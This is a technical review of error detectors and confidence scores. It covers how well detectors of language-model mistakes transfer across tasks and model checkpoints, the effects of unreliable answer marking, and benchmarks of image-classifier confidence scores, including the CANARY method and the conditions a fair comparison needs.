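Detectors have more trouble with new subjects than with new models. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest detector on trivia alone and then on four tasks together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

| Test task | Trivia only, AUROC and Brier | Four tasks, AUROC and Brier |
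|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864, 0.151 | 0.873, 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928, 0.194 | 0.987, 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606, 0.431 | 0.853, 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687, 0.164 | 0.881, 0.109 |
| School maths (in neither training set) | 0.624, 0.200 | 0.752, 0.121 |

The detector trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but it gave low probabilities to almost all the passages, including those the model could complete.

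Xiao and colleagues had better results when they moved their detector from MMLU to trivia. Its AUROC was about the same as that of a detector trained on trivia (0.896 and 0.895), but its ECE was higher (10.5% compared with 2.3%). Adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the trivia data lowered the ECE to 3.1% and left AUROC unchanged. Ranking, which AUROC measures, is what matters for withholding answers, but anyone who moves a detector to a new subject will probably need to choose a new threshold, which requires some marked answers from that subject.

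Even a correction to the probabilities can fail to transfer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.233 on MMLU without correction. A correction fitted on MMLU lowered the score to 0.112, and one fitted on the trivia set TriviaQA lowered it to 0.130. But a correction fitted on PopQA, another set of factual questions, raised it to 0.269.

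### Unreliable marking

A detector can only be as good as the marks it is trained on. Exact comparison with the answer key works for multiple-choice letters, but it marks "NYC" wrong if the key has "New York City". *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) therefore used another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to mark open answers. Marking with a language model has become the most popular method. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and finds that 61 used automatic marking, but only 14 of those compared it with human judgments.

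Small error rates in marking do the most damage when the language model is good. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the marker mislabels 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The marker then labels 140 answers "wrong", of which 95 are wrong and 45, almost a third, are correct.

Evaluations usually use the same marks as training, so they can miss the problem. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that evaluators can raise a method's ranking by choosing a way of marking that favors it.

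Sometimes an answer is marked wrong only because it was cut off. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested a small language model on school maths and found that the original length limit had cut off many answers. Under that limit, 60.6% of the answers were marked correct. With the limit doubled, 94.2% of the answers that contained a readable result were correct. A detector trained on the original marks would partly have learned to predict which answers would be cut off.

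### When the model changes

Companies update language models often, and each update changes which questions the models get wrong. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested whether error detectors still work after a model changes. They trained detectors on early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during its training) and tested them on later ones.

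Most questions that an early checkpoint gets right are also easy for a later one, so an outdated detector can still score well. To detect this, the researchers built contrast sets of questions that only one of two checkpoints answers correctly. The table gives AUROC on trivia, first for all questions and then for the contrast set.

| Source of the confidence scores | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
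|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an early checkpoint | 0.839, 0.500 | 0.830, 0.500 | 0.832, 0.500 |
| Detector trained on early checkpoints | 0.880, 0.748 | 0.834, 0.806 | 0.860, 0.688 |
| Detector trained on the later checkpoints | 0.890, 0.795 | 0.901, 0.840 | 0.898, 0.827 |

Copied scores ignore the new model and its answers, yet they reach at least 0.83 on the full set. They are useless on the contrast set, where each question's right and wrong answers have the same score. The detectors trained on early checkpoints do better, partly because later checkpoints answer more questions correctly. A rule that ignores the questions and rates later checkpoints' answers as more likely to be correct has a contrast-set AUROC of 0.783 for Marin 8B, close to the detector's 0.806, and 0.712 for Olmo 3 32B, above the detector's 0.688.

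Wang and colleagues also tested the general detector from *Generalized Correctness Models*. On the contrast set for Olmo 3 7B, it did about as well as a detector trained on the later checkpoints, but it did worse on the two larger models, where Qwen3-8B could answer fewer of the questions. A fixed detector may therefore become less useful as the models it checks improve. Training one detector on several checkpoints narrowed the gap but did not close it.

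### Difficulty in place of correctness

A detector can score well by recognising hard questions, without assessing the answers. If half of the questions are easy, with 95% of answers right, and half are hard, with 45% right, such a detector has an AUROC of about 0.80. This is enough to decide which questions to pass to a person, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

Real detectors can rely largely on the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal activations, taken after it had read the question but before it began to answer, to predict whether its answer would be correct. Detectors do somewhat better when they also see the answer. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of questions about financial reports, detectors that saw both had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79, which is 0.06 to 0.10 higher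 than detectors that saw only the question.

A detector that sees only the question might still pick up what a particular model knows, as well as how hard the question is for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models trained on different text. Model A's average predicted chance of knowing the answer was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on questions that only B got right and 41% on questions that only A got right. The detectors therefore picked up a little about the individual model.

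Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have hardly any special knowledge of their own correctness. Part of their evidence is that Llama3-70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, while another model was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama3-70B would. But Llama3-70B answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would be equally accurate, and the comparison provides little evidence about self-knowledge.

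Comparing answers to the same question removes question difficulty as a factor. Kirin did this with a detector that reads a model's internal activations during the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of its reasoning on logic puzzles, before it has stated an answer. Across different questions, the detector's AUROC was 0.758, but on a second set of 1,164 questions, simple facts about the question combined with the model's own token probabilities predicted correctness about as well as the detector did. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the detector scored the right one higher 74% of the time. This test used 73 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 84%. The same test on school maths was inconclusive.

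## Do the gains hold against simple baselines and under changed conditions?

Most results so far come from the researchers who proposed the methods, and those for images usually use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A confidence score that beats the maximum softmax score on these datasets may not beat it on photographs from a new camera or tissue samples from a new hospital. Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark to test this, and nearly every score designed to replace the softmax score did badly on at least part of it.

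### One benchmark for separate fields

Methods from misclassification detection, outlier detection, selective classification and the study of uncertainty are all meant to catch a classifier's wrong predictions in use, but each field has its own tests, so methods from different fields are rarely compared. For example, Jaeger and colleagues knew of no earlier comparison between ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence, and Deep Gamblers, although the three are technically similar. Deep Gamblers adds an output to which the network can assign part of its probability when an image is hard, which reduces its loss.

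The benchmark uses six datasets. Besides CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN, there are wild animals photographed by automatic cameras (iWildCam), tissue samples that may contain a tumour (Camelyon17), and ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad classes (BREEDS). The conditions change in three ways:

- Damage such as blur or noise makes the images harder to classify.
- New variants of the known classes appear, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape. The benchmark also counts new hospitals and new camera locations here.
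- Entirely new classes appear, which may resemble the known ones (a meerkat) or not (a house number).

With the ordinary test sets, this makes 23 test conditions. Jaeger and colleagues trained most networks five times, but ten times on Camelyon17, where results varied a lot, and only twice on BREEDS.

The simple scores in the comparison were the maximum softmax score, the entropy of the class probabilities and the largest raw score, each with and without Monte Carlo dropout. The more elaborate ones were ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, DeVries and Taylor's method, and Mahalanobis distance computed on a vision transformer. None of these learns from attacks, generated outliers or mixed images, so the benchmark doesn't directly test methods that do, but it does show how far a good result on CIFAR-10 can be trusted.

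The table gives AURC × 1,000 for convolutional networks, where lower is better.

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Wild animals | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
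| Wild animals, new locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| Tissue samples | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 |

All three learned scores beat the plain softmax score on CIFAR-10, but on the wild animals their AURC was 1.5 to 2.3 times that of softmax (lower is better). Two of the three methods owe their CIFAR-10 gains to higher classification accuracy rather than better detection of errors. Deep Gamblers, for instance, had higher accuracy than the softmax baseline (95.0% against 94.3%) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.934 against 0.937).

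Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature outperforms a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, but a method can still outperform it in particular tests. On the tissue samples, ConfidNet had half the AURC of the plain softmax score, and it kept a smaller lead at the new hospital.

Scores designed for outliers did best when the new classes were unrelated to the known ones, and usually did worse than the softmax score when the correct class was among the known ones. In one favourable case, a vision transformer had learned six of the ten digits and the other four were outliers. Mahalanobis distance did better than the softmax score there, with an AURC × 1,000 of 124 compared with 147. On ordinary photographs of wild animals, it did worse, with 188 compared with 86.

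The benchmark favors the softmax score more than it appears to, because Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to decide, for each score separately, whether to train the network with dropout. On CIFAR-100, this gave the softmax score a network with 75.1% accuracy and ConfidNet one with 73.3%. They also report the softmax score's results on a network with 73.3% accuracy, apparently the same one ConfidNet used. Its AURC × 1,000 there is 77.4, compared with ConfidNet's 72.7. ConfidNet therefore ranked that network's mistakes better, and did worse in the table because the softmax score had a more accurate classifier. The table is the right comparison for choosing a complete system, but testing whether an auxiliary detector has learned anything requires comparing both scores on the same classifier.

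### Larger networks

The pattern also holds on larger images. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and again found that popular calibration and outlier detection methods made mistakes harder to detect than they were with ordinary training and the softmax score.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* is a newer comparison of 19 scores that need no retraining, including the softmax score. It tests them on large pretrained networks, using damaged and unusual ImageNet photographs. Across the three networks in the main results, the softmax score had the lowest excess AURC of the 19 on one and the second lowest on the other two. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.807 on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, but only 0.423 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which is worse than chance. The study was meant to promote its own twentieth score, so there was no obvious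 reason to favour the softmax score over the other 18.

### A detector that needs no training

The new score, CANARY, combines the softmax score with a measure of how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class. It leaves the classifier as it is and works as follows:

1. Collect the features of all training images that the classifier gets right, and find the directions in which these features vary most (512 of them, for most networks).
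2. Remove those directions and keep the rest. With the 768 features of ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its remaining features to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
4. Convert the softmax score and the distance to percentiles, using the correct predictions on validation images.
5. Combine the two percentiles.

The second step discards most of the information about an image's class. The softmax score already contains this information, and the study found that distances based on it add almost nothing when combined with the score. The remaining directions show whether the image is odd in some way the score doesn't reflect.

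Let $s_m$ be the share of correct validation predictions with a softmax score no higher than the new image's, and $s_r$ the share with a larger distance. The combined score is

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m(x) + (1-w) \ln s_r(x),$$

where the weight $w$ is chosen on undamaged validation images. Suppose $w = 0.8$. An image with a fairly high softmax score but very odd features might have $s_m = 0.6$ and $s_r = 0.02$, which gives −1.19. A second image with $s_m = 0.4$ and $s_r = 0.5$ gets −0.87. CANARY trusts the second prediction more, although its softmax score is lower.

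The main test ran five networks, each on 77 sets of changed images. Seventy-five sets contain artificially damaged photographs (15 types of damage at five strengths). The other two are ImageNet-A, natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R, drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 of the 385 cases by excess AURC, and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. Excess AURC is a fair measure here because both scores rank the same predictions of the same classifier.

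Although the method never loses, its lead in average AUROC is small. The first column is for undamaged validation images and the next two are for changed ones.

| Network and dataset | Softmax, undamaged | Softmax, changed | CANARY, changed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.878 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.08 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 0.871 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.45 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ImageNet | 0.848 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.88 |
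| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.875 | 0.7915 | 0.7959 | 0.44 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.7871 | 0.7882 | 0.11 |

The gain is largest where the softmax score is weakest. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final training fit this pattern. The one with the better softmax score gained 0.08 points and the other gained 0.42. Gains also tend to be larger under natural changes. For Swin-B, another transformer, AUROC on ImageNet-R rose from 0.820 to 0.839.

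CANARY can't detect a mistake that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect. The person labeled "adult" because of a suit may be such a case, if the features closely match those of real adults in suits. fDBD, another score that needs no training, had a higher average AUROC than CANARY (about 0.80) on both CIFAR-100 networks, but it fell well below the softmax score on some ImageNet tests.

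Methods that retrain a classifier should be compared with simpler ones such as CANARY, which needs about 0.6 GB of stored features for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and adds about 50 microseconds per image. CANARY doesn't affect accuracy and needs no outliers. If a method takes days of extra training and gains half a point of AUROC over the softmax score, its users might have got the same improvement from a method like CANARY with very little extra computation.

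The study tested no retrained classifiers, so it is uncertain how CANARY compares with retraining. OpenMix raised AUROC on damaged CIFAR-100 images by 1.2 to 4.4 points, against 0.1 to 0.4 for CANARY, but the networks were different and the mistakes themselves also changed. These figures are still a reason to doubt that CANARY makes retraining pointless. The obvious experiment is to apply CANARY to both an ordinary classifier and one trained with OpenMix. CANARY helps less when the softmax score is already good, so the combined gain would probably be less than the sum of the two separate gains.

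### What a fair test needs

A classifier trained on generated samples often gets more images, more training time or both. If the ordinary classifier gets neither, the benefit of extra training can be mistaken for a benefit of the samples. For example, when Luo and colleagues compared methods using equal numbers of images, a method without generated data was better calibrated until they applied temperature scaling.

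A generator that multiplies the computing time for training by five should also be compared with an average of five ordinary networks. Rabanser and Papernot tested four confidence scores on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of network. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks came closest to a perfect ranking of predictions, ahead of temperature scaling and a method that corrects uncertain training labels.

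The generator's training data also affect the comparison. In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, replacing the convolutional network with a pretrained transformer cut AURC × 1,000 on CIFAR-100 from 70.2 to 14.2, mainly because accuracy rose from 75.1% to 91.6%. If a method relies on what a large image generator has learned, outperforming a classifier trained on only 50,000 small photographs is weak evidence of the value of ambiguous or unfamiliar samples.

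Accuracy is the easiest thing to mistake for error detection. Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 images and withhold their 200 least confident predictions:

| | Ordinary training | Training with generated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions in total | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong among the 200 withheld | 60 | 33 |
| Wrong among the 800 issued | 40 | 27 |
| Error rate among those issued | 5.0% | 3.4% |
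| Share of mistakes caught | 60% | 55% |

The error rate among issued predictions falls by a third because the new classifier makes fewer mistakes overall. Its confidence score catches a smaller share of its mistakes than the old classifier's did, so training on the generated samples has not made it better at detecting its own errors. The new classifier is still the better one to use, but a larger network or more labelled data might bring the same benefit.

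Mixup had a similar effect in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, it lowered AURC × 1,000 from 89.05 to 87.39, but excess AURC rose from 49.7 to 53.4 and AUROC fell slightly. Accuracy, calculated from AURC and excess AURC, rose from about 73.3% to 75.1%, which explains the lower AURC. To rule out this effect of accuracy, researchers can freeze the classifier and change only the confidence score, or compare against an ordinary classifier that is equally accurate.

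If generated outliers resemble the test outliers, a classifier that has learned to recognise only one kind of outlier will seem to recognise outliers in general. Abbas and colleagues used prompts that described the subjects of their test outliers, and Lee and colleagues tuned their GAN method on images from each outlier set. The same problem can arise in tests on damaged images, since a blend of two photographs is itself a kind of damaged image. Researchers should fix the generator and all its settings before they choose the test outliers, or have someone else choose them.

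FPR95 sets its threshold using the correct predictions in the test set, so a user could not have picked that threshold in advance. Jaeger and colleagues tested one that could be, using ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. They used validation images to find the threshold that let the classifier answer as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate below 15%, with a chosen level of certainty. The error rate stayed below the limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it on damaged ones, and requiring more certainty only delayed this.

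CANARY keeps its tuning data fairly separate from its test data, because every setting is chosen using undamaged images of known classes. The separation isn't complete, since the damaged ImageNet photographs are altered copies of the validation images. But only one weight is tuned, so this overlap can give CANARY little advantage.

Without several training runs, a gain due to chance can be mistaken for a real improvement. Arunan's spectral monitor, which failed completely with one of its three seeds, is an extreme case, but smaller differences need even more care. What the seeds should vary depends on the method. In the CANARY study, five seeds change how the validation images are split when choosing the weight, but each network is a single downloaded copy. That is reasonable for a score added to a finished network, but a method that retrains the network has to repeat the training.

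Artificial damage is easy to test on because a program can apply it to any image, but success there doesn't guarantee success on natural changes. Of CANARY's 385 cases, 375 use artificial damage and only ten are natural. One variant in the study measured how unusual an image is compared with all training images, instead of only those of the predicted class. It was good enough on artificial damage, but on ImageNet-A it helped less, and it made results worse for ViT-B/16.

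Results can worsen much more when the images come from a new hospital. On tissue samples from familiar hospitals, Jaeger and colleagues' transformer with Monte Carlo dropout had an AURC × 1,000 of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the plain softmax score (lower is better). At the new hospital, the figures were 304 for dropout and 62.5 for softmax. The training settings that worked best for dropout on familiar images produced a classifier with 60.5% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 83.4% for the classifier used with the softmax score.
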